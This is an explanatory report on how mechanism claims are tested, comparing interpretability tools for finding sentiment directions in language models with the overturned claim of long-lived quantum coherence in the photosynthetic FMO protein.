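# What overturned mechanism claims in biophysics teach about evidence in mechanistic interpretability

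## Mechanism claims and the tools used to study the inside of AI models

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, much as biophysics explains what proteins, cells and animals do by physical processes. Both fields depend on instruments that return strong signals, but several different causes can usually produce the same signal. Researchers risk error when they name one cause before ruling out the others. Biophysics has the longer record of such errors. In the best-known example, researchers interpreted oscillations in laser measurements of photosynthetic proteins as long-lived quantum transport of energy. Similar errors have begun to appear in interpretability, which is a much younger field. The comparison between the two fields is original to this report except where a source is named.

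### What a mechanism claim asserts

To make a mechanism claim is to say which part or process produces an observed effect, and how. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of a mechanism from the philosophy of science: "entities and activities, organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon". On this definition, a researcher who finds a suggestive part inside a network also has to show what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole system.

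A small example will serve for the rest of the section. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a list of numbers is a point in a space with many dimensions. One can therefore ask whether praise lies further along some line through that space than complaint does. "The model encodes sentiment along this direction" sounds like a single statement, but it usually carries five:

1. The signal is real. Praise and complaint do differ along the direction, and they will differ again on fresh text.
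2. It comes from the named source. The difference reflects sentiment, and not something that tends to accompany sentiment, such as topic or a handful of telltale words.
3. The source has a causal effect. Moving the activations along the direction changes what the model writes.
4. The effect is specific to that source. An equally large change in some other direction does not do the same, and this one leaves unrelated abilities alone.
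5. It matters in normal operation. The model relies on the direction when it processes ordinary text and nobody is interfering.

Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the next. For example, researchers may be able to change a model's output by intervening on a direction that plays no part in how the model normally produces that output.

Researchers often conflate the five, partly because of vocabulary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers on a scale taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The scale rises from association (does A go with B?) to intervention (does changing A change B?) to counterfactuals (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). The wording of roughly half of the claims could be read as asserting more than the method had established.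 The exercise graded verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it measures loose language and does not show that half of the findings are wrong. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the field's unsettled terminology.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all modern language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers and outputs a score for every token that could come next. Training fixes the network's weights, but its activations, the numbers it computes at an internal point while processing an input, change with every text.

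A layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position it computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from each position it can draw on. The better the match, the more of that position's "value" the head copies across. The MLP works on each position separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which heads route information and MLPs transform it, often supplying stored facts.

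Both kinds add their output to a running sum of activations, the residual stream. If h₀ is the list of numbers for a token at the start, then after the first layer

h₁ = h₀ + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP),

and each later layer adds its own two terms. Setting aside some rescaling between layers, the stream at any depth equals the starting numbers plus everything that earlier components have added. This is convenient for research, because one can take out, swap or add a single contribution. It also creates a difficulty that will return, since two components can add the same information and either can then cover for the loss of the other.

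Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, traced how sentiment moves through this machinery in GPT-2 small, an early model that is tiny by current standards. They gave it prompts of the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Most of the processing happened in nine attention heads. Some copied sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, and others used all three words to produce the word that completes the sentence.

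*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions that span many neurons, and they need special tools to find them.

### Five tools and their limits

A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. For sentiment, researchers collect activations on positive and negative words and fit a boundary between the two groups. The line at right angles to the boundary is a candidate sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues compared directions from five methods, including a probe, in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The similarity between any two was 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, while a random direction had a similarity below 0.03 to each of them. On ordinary web text,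 78% to 89% of the tokens at the far ends of these directions were positive or negative as predicted, based on labels from another model, GPT-4, that received only a cursory human check.

An accurate probe is decent evidence that the signal is real, but no evidence that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues list the ways in which such a probe can mislead: it may have picked up a property that merely correlates with the target, later layers may never use the information, and a flexible enough probe can do well on noise. A common check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. If the probe also does well on random labels, its accuracy mainly reflects its own capacity. Failure is ambiguous too, since the property may be present in a form that the probe cannot read.

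**Ablation** means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. The experimenter can set a component's output to zero or replace it with an average over many texts. For a direction there is a finer version. If w is the direction, scaled to length one, and h·w is the distance that the activation h extends along it, then

h − (h·w)w

is the same activation with that one direction flattened and everything else intact. Tigges and colleagues did this at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on sentences from real film reviews. They kept only examples that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100% by construction. It fell to 62%, a loss of 76% of the accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

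The experiment supports a causal effect, and because the reviews were ordinary text, it also gives some evidence about normal operation. But the random control is weaker than it looks. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/d of an activation's squared length, which for this model is less than a thousandth, so removing it hardly disturbs anything. A direction chosen because it separates praise from complaint may carry a good deal more, and some of the damage could come simply from removing more of the activation. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), a study of emotion directions, uses a stricter design with fifty random controls per model, each matched to the real ablation in how much it changes the activations. Even this controls only for the size of the change, not for its direction or later effects.

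An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because when two pathways carry the same information, the model can lose one and still behave the same way.

**Activation patching** replaces an activation from one run with that from another to test its causal effect. The experimenter takes two matched texts, say "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", records the activations on the first, and inserts one of them while the model processes the second. The effect is the difference in some score M, such as the model's preference for "good" over "bad" as the next word:

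effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run).

Patching inserts values from a real text, so it disrupts the model less than zeroing a component does. It can also change an activation along a single direction and leave the rest as it was. In Pythia-1.4b, Tigges and colleagues swapped only the sentiment component, in the single best layer, between the two phrases in each of 460 pairs from film reviews. The model's sentiment prediction flipped in 53.5% of pairs, compared with 0.6% when they swapped a random direction.

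That headline figure comes from the one method of the five that finds its direction by optimising the effect of patching. Directions from the four simpler methods flipped between 12% and 17%. All easily beat the random direction, so the causal effect is not in doubt, but its size depends heavily on the method used to find the direction. The optimised direction was trained on simple template sentences and tested on real reviews, which counts in its favour. Tigges and colleagues still warn that the method can overfit or push activations into states the model does not normally enter.

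Another limit of patching, whichever direction is chosen, is that it shows only that changing a part is enough to shift the output on average. Joshi and colleagues point out that papers often then call the part *the* mechanism, which would be true only if the behaviour depended on it and no other part could do the same job.

**Steering** adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The activations h become h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Tigges and colleagues started from a glowing film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations grew steadily more hostile but stayed readable. Steering along other directions can make text less readable. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know which text was which all agreed that steering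 between joy and anger had shifted the tone as intended. However, while the text steered towards joy stayed fluent, the text steered towards anger became garbled profanity.

The shift in tone does not seem to prove, as the paper claims, that the model uses these directions when it generates emotional text. The raters' verdict establishes a causal effect, but the collapse suggests that the vector disturbed much else besides anger, and neither result shows what the model does without steering. Joshi and colleagues rightly argue that steering finds a way to change behaviour, but that it takes further evidence to show that the model itself computes with the variable being steered.

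A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It approximates an activation as

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …,

where the d's are the learned directions, usually called features, and almost all of the z's are zero for any given input. The other four tools start from a concept or a component that the researcher has picked. An SAE starts from neither, which is its attraction for anyone who wants to know what a model contains without guessing first. People, or another model, then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name.

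An SAE measures how well a small number of directions can rebuild the activations. A good rebuild does not show that the features are named correctly, that the model uses them, or that the set is unique. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train an SAE twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. They recommend intervening on any feature to test whether removing it removes the concept from the output, whether activating it alone is enough to produce the concept, and whether it affects anything else. An SAE might well split sentiment into separate features for, say, praise of acting and praise of food. Tigges and colleagues suspected that their own sentiment direction could be split in this way.

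### Confounders, null models and identifiability

A **confounder** is another cause that can produce the same signal as the claimed one. Suppose most of the negative reviews in a training set discuss horror films. A probe trained to detect sentiment may then detect horror instead, and testing it on more reviews from the same collection will not reveal the mistake. Intervention helps because it can distinguish "A causes B" from "something else causes both". But interventions have their own confounders. Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction will change its output, so the matched random controls are very important.

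A **null model** is a system known to lack the claimed mechanism, which researchers analyze in the same way for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a famous example from 2009, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

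Neural networks offer an easier null model than the fish. One keeps the architecture, replaces the trained weights with random ones, and repeats the whole analysis on B such networks. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

so a hundred random networks can bring it down to about 0.01 at best. The paper applies this to sentiment probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, using 1,000 film reviews. At every layer the probe beat guessing by a wide margin. At no layer could the test tell the trained network from the hundred random ones, although the gap widened towards the later layers. The likely reason is mundane: a random network still gives each word its own numbers, and a classifier can learn from those which words go with praise.

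This shows that a sentiment probe proves little by itself, but it does not refute Tigges and colleagues, who studied other models and relied on interventions. The choice of null model also determines which question a test answers. In a second test, the paper kept a small model's trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. A probe for the latitude and longitude of place names explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had run, and about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something there, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly overstated the layers' contribution.

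**Identifiability** is the question of whether the available data could single out one explanation among the candidates. For example, a model could represent sentiment with one direction that runs from negative to positive, or with two, one for positive sentiment and one for negative. Tigges and colleagues found a direction x for emotionally charged words of either sign, in addition to the sentiment direction y. Then x + y can serve as a direction for positive sentiment and x − y as one for negative, and we can recover x and y just as easily from those two. Both descriptions span the same plane in activation space, and Tigges and colleagues conclude that the distinction between one sentiment direction and two is not well defined.

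*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several explanations can fit the same evidence. With probes and SAEs, many different explanations may fit the same recorded activations, and researchers can reduce the number by accepting only certain kinds, such as simple ones. With ablation and patching, the network may contain several pathways that each suffice for the behaviour, and only more targeted interventions can then tell the candidates apart. Repeating the same measurement on a larger sample doesn't resolve the ambiguity in either case. A researcher who has only one explanation may never notice that others fit too.

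### How the cases were chosen

The evidence below comes from four disputes in biophysics and four in interpretability. The biophysics disputes concern photosynthesis, general anaesthesia, ultrasound stimulation of the brain, and magnetic sensing. The interpretability disputes concern the attention heads credited with learning from examples in a prompt, sparse autoencoders, where a model stores facts, and language models that report on their own activations. In each case, researchers attributed a striking signal to a particular cause, and a later test distinguished that cause from alternative explanations.

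These criteria exclude mechanism claims that survived their first good test, because those caused no dispute, and claims that nobody has tested. The eight cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often mechanism claims fail in either field. Researchers have also since challenged some of the corrections.

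## Photosynthesis: oscillations read first as quantum transport, then as vibration

In green sulphur bacteria, a small protein called the Fenna-Matthews-Olson (FMO) complex carries energy from a large light-collecting antenna to a reaction centre, where the energy separates electric charges. In 2007 a group at Berkeley reported that laser signals from this protein oscillate for much longer than theory seemed to allow, and took the oscillation as a sign that energy moves through the protein like a wave. Later experiments confirmed the long-lived oscillations, but by 2020 most of the groups that had retested them attributed them to molecular vibrations instead.

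### The protein and its excitons

FMO consists of three identical units. Each holds seven molecules of bacteriochlorophyll, the pigment that absorbs light, and an eighth that attaches loosely and often comes off during purification. FMO became a favourite test case because it dissolves in water, has a known structure and contains few enough pigments for detailed calculation.

When a pigment absorbs light, one of its electrons moves to a higher-energy state. The pigments in FMO sit so close together that their excited states interact, and an excitation can spread over several of them. This shared excited state has a definite energy and is called an exciton. The seven pigments give seven excitons, with energies from about 12,120 to 12,670 cm⁻¹. These figures are wavenumbers, the number of waves of the matching light that fit into one centimetre. The high-energy excitons lie towards the antenna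 and the low-energy ones towards the reaction centre, so energy moves towards the reaction centre as it passes to lower-energy excitons. In the standard account, described in the review *Quantum biology revisited* (Cao, Cogdell and colleagues, 2020), energy hops at random from one exciton to the next while the surroundings take up the surplus.

The wavelike alternative depends on superposition. A very short laser pulse contains a broad range of energies, so it can excite two excitons together, in the state

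Ψ = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂,

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the excitons and c₁ and c₂ set their shares. The phases of the two parts advance at different rates. A measurement that is sensitive to both therefore contains a term that oscillates as

cos[(E₁ − E₂)t / ħ],

where E₁ and E₂ are the two energies and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. This oscillation is a quantum beat, and its frequency gives the energy gap between the excitons. It lasts only while the many proteins in the sample keep the same phase relation between the two states. That lasting phase relation is what physicists mean by coherence. Because the surroundings jostle each pigment and shift its energy at random, the phases drift apart from protein to protein and the beat fades, a process known as dephasing.

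### Three pulses and a waiting time

The Berkeley group used two-dimensional electronic spectroscopy. One measurement goes as follows:

1. A first laser pulse puts the pigments into a superposition of their ground state and their excited states, which evolves for a short time τ.
2. A second pulse turns this into an excited exciton or a superposition of two excitons. It can also send a pigment back to its ground state, a possibility that matters later. The sample then evolves undisturbed for the waiting time T.
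3. A third pulse creates another superposition of ground and excited states, which radiates a weak signal after a further time t. The experimenters combine the signal with a reference pulse to record its phase as well as its strength.

The experimenters hold T fixed, repeat the measurement for many values of τ, and apply a Fourier transform along both τ and t to convert oscillations in time into frequencies. The result is a map with excitation energy on one axis and detection energy on the other. An exciton that absorbs and emits at its own energy gives a peak on the diagonal. A peak off the diagonal, or cross peak, means exciting one state affects another. If a cross peak is present at T = 0, the two states are coupled, and if it grows as T increases, energy has moved between them.

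Researchers repeat the measurement at many waiting times to see how the peaks change. The peaks rise and decay smoothly as energy moves, and some also oscillate. After subtracting the smooth part, researchers can measure the oscillation's frequency and how fast it fades.

### What the first experiments found

In the Berkeley experiment, Gregory Engel, Graham Fleming and co-workers cooled FMO to 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They recorded spectra at 33 waiting times between 0 and 660 femtoseconds (fs, millionths of a billionth of a second), according to Berkeley Lab, and the beats persisted to the end of that window. Berkeley Lab's *New quantum secrets of photosynthesis* (2007) presented the result as the answer to the long-standing mystery of how photosynthesis moves energy so quickly with less than five percent lost as heat.

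Cao and colleagues recall that another group had already seen a beat between excitons in FMO in 1997, at only 19 K, and that it faded in about 200 fs. A superposition of ground and excited states in the same protein lasts about 70 fs at low temperature, and nobody had a good reason to expect a superposition of two excited states to last ten times as long.

Because bacteria do not live at 77 K, the next experiments used warmer samples. In *Long-lived quantum coherence in photosynthetic complexes at physiological temperature* (2010), Panitchayangkoon, Hayes and colleagues, in a team led by Engel, measured FMO at 77, 125, 150 and 277 K. They followed one cross peak, between the first and third excitons. The beats agreed in frequency and phase at all four temperatures but faded faster as the temperature rose. At 277 K (4 °C) they remained visible for about 300 fs. In the same year, Elisabetta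 Collini, Gregory Scholes and co-workers reported beats in a light-harvesting protein from marine algae. *A Theoretical Investigation Into Energy Transfer In Photosynthetic Open Quantum Systems* (2015) gives the sample temperature as 294 K, and *The Physical Basis for Long-lived Electronic Coherence in Photosynthetic Light Harvesting Systems* (2011) gives the duration of the beats as up to 400 fs.

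Durations like these are easy to misread because a beat stays visible for longer than its decay constant, the time its amplitude takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. Panitchayangkoon and colleagues followed the beat at 277 K for 300 fs, but its decay constant was 130 fs, so only a tenth of the original amplitude was left by 300 fs.

Panitchayangkoon and colleagues ran controls by switching the order of the first two pulses, which changes which peaks should oscillate. If the beats are between excitons, the cross peak should oscillate in one order and stay smooth in the other, and the diagonal peak should do the reverse. At 277 K the cross peak behaved as predicted, and the diagonal peak stayed smooth in the order where it should. They concluded that the beats were electronic, produced by a superposition of excitons. But the controls tested a prediction of the favoured explanation,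 not what a vibration would have done at the same points of the map. The beat frequency also fitted badly, at about 160 cm⁻¹ when the calculated gap between the two excitons was 198 cm⁻¹.

Researchers built much larger claims on this signal. If the beat is electronic, the excitation moves as a wave. A wave can explore several routes together and avoid getting stuck at a local minimum of energy, which would improve efficiency. If it does improve efficiency, natural selection may have tuned the protein to preserve the wavelike motion. Panitchayangkoon and colleagues made all of these claims, relying for the claim about efficiency on simulations in which it peaked near body temperature. They also suggested that coherence lasted "long enough to perform a rudimentary quantum computational operation" and that the protein could inspire devices that compute at high temperature. Such devices would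 have been very useful, because quantum computers lose coherence within moments even close to absolute zero. The science writer Philip Ball reported in *Is photosynthesis quantum-ish?* (2018) that the comparison with quantum computing had largely disappeared, and Engel himself agreed that it used "the wrong language".

To explain why the beats lasted, the group proposed that the protein moves the energies of neighbouring pigments up and down together. Both excitons would then shift by the same amount, so the gap between them, which sets the beat frequency, would hardly change. The beats were the main evidence for this hypothesis.

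### Why a vibration gives a similar signal

Pigment molecules also vibrate. A pulse short enough to excite two excitons is usually short enough to start vibrations in step throughout the sample, and these make the signal oscillate too. Cao and colleagues note that researchers studying purple bacteria in the early 1990s saw beats and attributed them to vibrations. Yet the papers that started the excitement over FMO did not consider vibrations as an explanation, according to *Quantum biology revisited*, a statement from the Hamburg research centre CFEL that accompanied the 2020 review of the same name.

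In FMO the frequencies happen to coincide. Several gaps between excitons lie at about 150 to 240 cm⁻¹, and so do a number of vibrations already known from other measurements, as Thyrhaug, Tempelaar and colleagues (2017), in *Unravelling coherences in the Fenna-Matthews-Olson complex*, point out. An example shows how hard it is to separate the two by frequency. Light needs 33,356 fs to travel one centimetre, so the period of a beat is

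period in fs = 33,356 / wavenumber in cm⁻¹.

Suppose a beat between excitons has a frequency of 160 cm⁻¹ and a vibration has one of 185 cm⁻¹. (Both values are illustrative.) Their periods are 208 fs and 180 fs. If they start in step, they drift apart slowly, and the vibration gains a full cycle only after

33,356 / (185 − 160) ≈ 1,330 fs,

or 1.3 picoseconds (ps, thousands of femtoseconds). That is roughly how much signal one needs to tell them apart without further assumptions. After 660 fs, the length of the first experiment, they differ by half a cycle, and after 300 fs by less than a quarter.

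A longer recording does not help much once one of the beats has died out. A decaying beat has no sharp frequency, and its spread in wavenumbers is roughly 33,356 / (π × decay constant in fs). For the 130 fs beat at 277 K, the spread is about 80 cm⁻¹, so the mismatch between 160 and 198 cm⁻¹ could neither support the electronic explanation nor count strongly against it. Later experiments put the decay constant of the electronic beat at 150 fs or less even at 77 K. If they are right, its frequency could never have identified it reliably. Fitting a model to the signal can improve on this limit, but the answer then depends on which beats the model includes.

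The measurement had an identifiability problem, and recording the same beat more cleanly would not have solved it. According to Ball, Engel later acknowledged that the original experiments could not definitively distinguish the two possibilities.

### From two explanations to four

*Origin of Long Lived Coherences in Light-Harvesting Complexes* (Christensson, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2012) soon complicated the choice with a theoretical model in which excitons and vibrations mix. When a vibration has nearly the same energy as the gap between two excitons, the stationary states of the system are partly electronic and partly vibrational, or "vibronic". Light excites these states easily because they are partly electronic, while their vibrational part is much less sensitive to the fluctuations in the surroundings that destroy electronic phase.

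At 77 K, the model produced mixed electronic and vibrational beats with a decay time of 1.3 ps, close to the 1.2 ps that experimenters had measured. Purely electronic beats in the same model faded in about 200 fs. The long-lived states were mostly vibrations on a single pigment, and the model let each pigment's energy fluctuate independently. It therefore reproduced the long beats without assuming correlated motion in the protein. Simulations of the protein's atoms had found no support for such motion.

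Chin, Prior and colleagues (2012), in *Electronic coherence and recoherence in pigment protein complexes*, took a middle position. In their account a vibration is also essential, but it acts on the excitons, creating new electronic coherence to replace what the surroundings destroy. In a simplified simulation at 77 K, a vibration at 180 cm⁻¹, near an exciton gap of 150 cm⁻¹, made the coherence last about 950 fs instead of 280 fs. If this account is right, the beats would be electronic, even though a vibration sustains them.

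In 2013, David Jonas and co-workers proposed a third explanation, that the beats come from vibrations in the electronic ground state. The second laser pulse can return a pigment to this state and leave it vibrating, and mixing with excitons can make the vibration much more visible in the spectrum. Molecules in the ground state no longer carry an electronic excitation, so their vibrations cannot show energy transfer. Chenu, Christensson and colleagues (2013), in *Enhancement of Vibronic and Ground-State Vibrational Coherences in 2D Spectra*, compared vibronic and ground-state beats in a model of two coupled FMO pigments. The vibronic beats were larger at first but faded faster, so both were similar in size at long waiting times.

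By 2013, the candidate explanations for the oscillations were a superposition of excitons, a vibration in the excited state, a vibration in the ground state, and a mixture of exciton and vibration. They have very different implications for transport, but may all produce almost the same curve in a single cross peak.

### Changing the vibrations, then the excitons

The most direct way to find the source of a frequency is to alter one candidate and see whether the frequency changes. Engel's group tried this early, in *Robustness of electronic coherence in the Fenna–Matthews–Olson complex* (Hayes, Wen and colleagues, 2011). They replaced nearly all the carbon in the protein with the heavier isotope carbon-13, and in another sample replaced part of the hydrogen with deuterium. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, but the excitons should barely change. The beat at the cross peak between the two lowest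 excitons kept the same frequency and decay, so Hayes and colleagues concluded that it was electronic.

The design is sensible, but the expected effect is small. Vibrational frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of the mass, so replacing carbon-12 with carbon-13 would slow even a vibration that involves only carbon by about 4% (√(12/13) ≈ 0.96). For a beat at 180 cm⁻¹, that is a shift of about 7 cm⁻¹, which moves the oscillation by only a fifth of a cycle over a picosecond. Finding no change is good evidence against a vibration only if the measurement could have detected a shift that small.

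In *Coherent wavepackets in the Fenna-Matthews-Olson complex are robust to excitonic-structure perturbations* (2018), Maiuri, Ostroumov and colleagues genetically altered the protein around the pigments, which changed the energies of the excitons, and measured the beats with a simpler two-pulse technique. Cao and colleagues describe the resulting gaps between exciton energies as radically different from one mutant to another. If the beats came from excitons, the beat frequencies should have changed with the gaps, but the frequencies hardly changed.

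Both experiments found no change, and taken at face value they contradict each other. The mutant study deserves more weight because the explanation it tested predicted a large shift. Interpreting it also takes less theory than interpreting any other test in this dispute. One has to know that the mutations changed the gaps, and that the gap sets the frequency of an electronic beat, which every side accepts.

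In a second test, Maiuri and colleagues tuned the first pulse to the lowest exciton alone, so that it could not easily create a superposition of two excitons. They traced the main part of the oscillations to ground-state vibrations. Because excitons spread over several pigments, these vibrations also showed up at the absorption energies of other pigments. This helps explain how a vibration could appear where the first experiments had looked for a link between excitons. Two of Maiuri's co-authors had a stake in the original claim. Robert Blankenship co-wrote the 2007 and 2010 papers on FMO, and Scholes co-wrote the 2010 paper on algae.

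The mutant study concerns beats that last for picoseconds. It leaves open whether a short-lived electronic beat exists alongside them.

Ball describes two less conclusive attempts to settle the matter with artificial molecules. Engel's group linked pairs of light-absorbing molecules, chosen so that exciton and vibration energies did not coincide, and reported beats that were absent from the vibrational spectrum. Dwayne Miller's group in Hamburg tested pairs of dye molecules on a more flexible linker and concluded that the long-lived beats were vibrational. Since the molecules differed, neither result transfers directly to the protein.

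### Filtering by polarisation

Thyrhaug and colleagues returned to natural FMO at 77 K and tried to distinguish vibrations from superpositions of excitons within one experiment. Each pigment most strongly absorbs light polarised along one direction, that of its transition dipole. A vibration confined to one pigment involves a single dipole direction, whereas a superposition of excitons generally involves two. The team set the polarisations of the laser pulses and the detected signal to 45°, −45°, 90° and 0°, which suppressed signals from parallel dipoles about 125-fold. They compared the result with the usual all-parallel arrangement.

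Thyrhaug and colleagues observed two kinds of beat. A strong early beat disappeared completely within 240 fs, with decay constants between 50 and 150 fs. Its period roughly matched the gap between the two lowest excitons, so they identified it as the electronic beat. They could not measure its frequency accurately because a single cycle at 150 cm⁻¹ takes 222 fs, nearly as long as the beat lasted. Weaker beats at 170 and 210 cm⁻¹ persisted with a decay time of about 2 ps.

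Some of the long beats survived the filter, which was meant to remove ordinary vibrations. Mixing between excitons and vibrations can produce beats that survive, because it can make the direction of a pigment's absorption oscillate at the vibrational frequency. The team then mapped where in the spectrum each frequency appeared and in which direction its phase rotated. In the part of the signal they analysed, the phase of a ground-state vibration should rotate in only one direction, while a beat in the excited state should produce both directions with equal strength.

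With parallel pulses, the strongest long-lived beats rotated in one direction and formed a square below the diagonal, the pattern expected of ground-state vibrations. With crossed pulses, a weaker component also appeared, which rotated the other way and faded in about 570 fs. That is too long for the electronic beat measured in the same sample, and Thyrhaug and colleagues assigned the component to a vibronic state. They attributed most of the long-lived signal to ground-state vibration and a smaller part to the excited state.

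This design tested more of the rival explanations than any other, but it relied heavily on theory to do so. The expected patterns come from idealised systems, and the assignments were supported by a simulation of seven pigments, each with one vibration at 160 cm⁻¹. The simulation reproduced the main features with parallel and crossed pulses, but its signal for the excited-state beat was too weak, and it produced extra features at high energies. The Huang-Rhys factor, a standard measure of the coupling between vibration and excitation, was 0.02 in this simulation and 0.22 in the one by Chin and colleagues, so the two groups started from different assumptions about the pigments. Thyrhaug and colleagues also found no significant beats at 350 and 500 cm⁻¹, which the 2007 paper had reported.

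### Room temperature and the width of a peak

The biological claim was about the temperatures at which organisms live, but for years no independent group had confirmed the long-lived electronic beats at those temperatures. Duan, Prokhorenko and colleagues (2017), in *Nature does not rely on long-lived electronic quantum coherence*, measured FMO at 296 K (23 °C). Miller, who co-led the work, had been sceptical for some time.

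Their main number came from the width of a peak. Measured across the diagonal, the width Δ shows how quickly a superposition of ground and excited states loses its phase. They found Δ = 175 cm⁻¹, and

33,356 / (π × 175) ≈ 60 fs.

They also looked for beats directly. The slowest oscillation that stood out from the noise was at about 600 cm⁻¹, too fast to be a beat between excitons in their model, where no two differ in energy by more than about 490 cm⁻¹. At the cross peak that Panitchayangkoon and colleagues had studied, any oscillation was smaller than 5% of the signal.

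The last result rules out a large long-lived beat but not a small one. The long-lived beats that Thyrhaug and colleagues saw with parallel pulses were also below 5%, and Maiuri and colleagues found picosecond vibrations at room temperature. Duan and colleagues' measurements were probably too noisy to show them.

The width of the peak raises a deeper difficulty. It measures the phase between the ground state and an exciton, whereas the dispute is about the phase between two excitons. Panitchayangkoon and colleagues knew that the first was short-lived and claimed that the second was not. To get from one to the other one needs a theory of the surroundings. In the simplified version that Cao and colleagues give, random shifts in the pigments' energies reduce the coherence between two excitons by the factor

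exp(−γ E k_B T t² / ħ²).

E measures how strongly a pigment interacts with its surroundings, k_B T is the thermal energy, with T now the temperature, and t is time. The number γ depends on how differently the two excitons are spread over the pigments. It is 2 if they are on separate pigments and 0 if they share the same pigments in the same proportions. For a superposition of the ground state and an exciton, the corresponding number is 1 when the exciton is on one pigment. Excitons in FMO are fairly localised, so a beat between them should fade about as fast as expected from the peak width, or faster. At 300 K, Cao and colleagues calculate 50 fs for the beat between excitons and 75 fs for the superposition with the ground state.

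But the formula assumes that the pigments' energies fluctuate independently, which Engel's group denied. If the energies fluctuate together, the peak can be broad even when the beat lasts a long time. Using the width to refute the original explanation therefore requires separate evidence on how the protein moves. Several simulations of the protein found either no such correlations or only very slow ones that would make no practical difference.

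Irgen-Gioro, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic coherence lifetimes of the Fenna–Matthews–Olson complex and light harvesting complex II*, compared the two lifetimes directly. As a control, they first used the isolated pigment in solution, which has only one excited electronic state within reach of the laser, so all its beats must be vibrational. They fitted the slow beats at late times, extended the fit back to the start and subtracted it. This left no beats in the isolated pigment, but in FMO a fast beat remained, with a lifetime of about 60 fs, as predicted from the peak width.

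In a second protein, from purple bacteria, the remaining beat lasted about 80 fs, compared with the 42 to 56 fs predicted from the peak widths, so peak widths do not always predict a beat's lifetime reliably. The identification of the fast beat in FMO is also imperfect, because its frequency was 350 to 390 cm⁻¹ and the nearest energy gap is between two excitons that should be only weakly coupled. Irgen-Gioro and colleagues also found that slow scans shorten a beat's apparent lifetime, because the laser pulses drift out of step. In the purple-bacteria protein, beats that had seemed to fade in about 100 fs lasted for many picoseconds when a whole scan took less than two seconds. A short measured lifetime is therefore weak evidence that a beat is electronic.

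### Cooling the protein to 20 K

Temperature also helps distinguish electronic beats from vibrations, because cooling should prolong electronic beats much more. Duan, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Dynamical Quantum Coherences in the Fenna-Matthews-Olson Complex*, measured FMO at 20, 50, 80 and 150 K. At 20 K, the electronic beat for the two lowest excitons had a decay constant of 105 ± 26 fs and was gone within 500 fs. The decay constant was 96 ± 40 fs at 50 K and 81 ± 26 fs at 80 K, and at 150 K the beat did not complete one oscillation.

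The error ranges of the first three values overlap, so the measurements do not establish a steady decline between 20 and 80 K. The values also depend on a fit, which the team started from an electronic beat at 150 cm⁻¹, the gap in their own model, and several vibrations known from other experiments. This is reasonable when a beat fades within one or two cycles, but it assumes that an electronic beat exists at roughly that frequency.

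The long-lived signal is easier to interpret because its frequencies at 20 K (167, 180, 191 and 202 cm⁻¹) fit known vibrations of the pigments. Oscillations this close in frequency alternately reinforce and cancel each other, and the combined signal grew again between 1,000 and 1,700 fs. Chin and colleagues had proposed that a vibration could revive electronic coherence, and someone looking for that effect could easily mistake this growth for it.

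The study also describes how early models used a small value for the interaction between pigments and their surroundings, 35 cm⁻¹, to fit the long lifetimes in the first results. More detailed simulations later gave 150 to 200 cm⁻¹. That the early models agreed with the early experiments was therefore weaker support than it appeared, since the experiments had helped to choose the parameter. The published version, *Quantum coherent energy transport in the Fenna–Matthews–Olson complex at low temperature* (2022), concludes that electronic coherence could in principle sustain energy transfer at 20 K but is irrelevant at the temperatures where the bacteria live.

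### Where the dispute stood in 2020

Cao and colleagues had already concluded in a review that the long-lived beats in FMO are vibrations, mostly in the electronic ground state, and the temperature series extended that conclusion. Electronic beats do exist, but at room temperature they typically fade in less than 100 fs. Researchers again favoured the old account, in which energy hops downhill between partly localised excitons.

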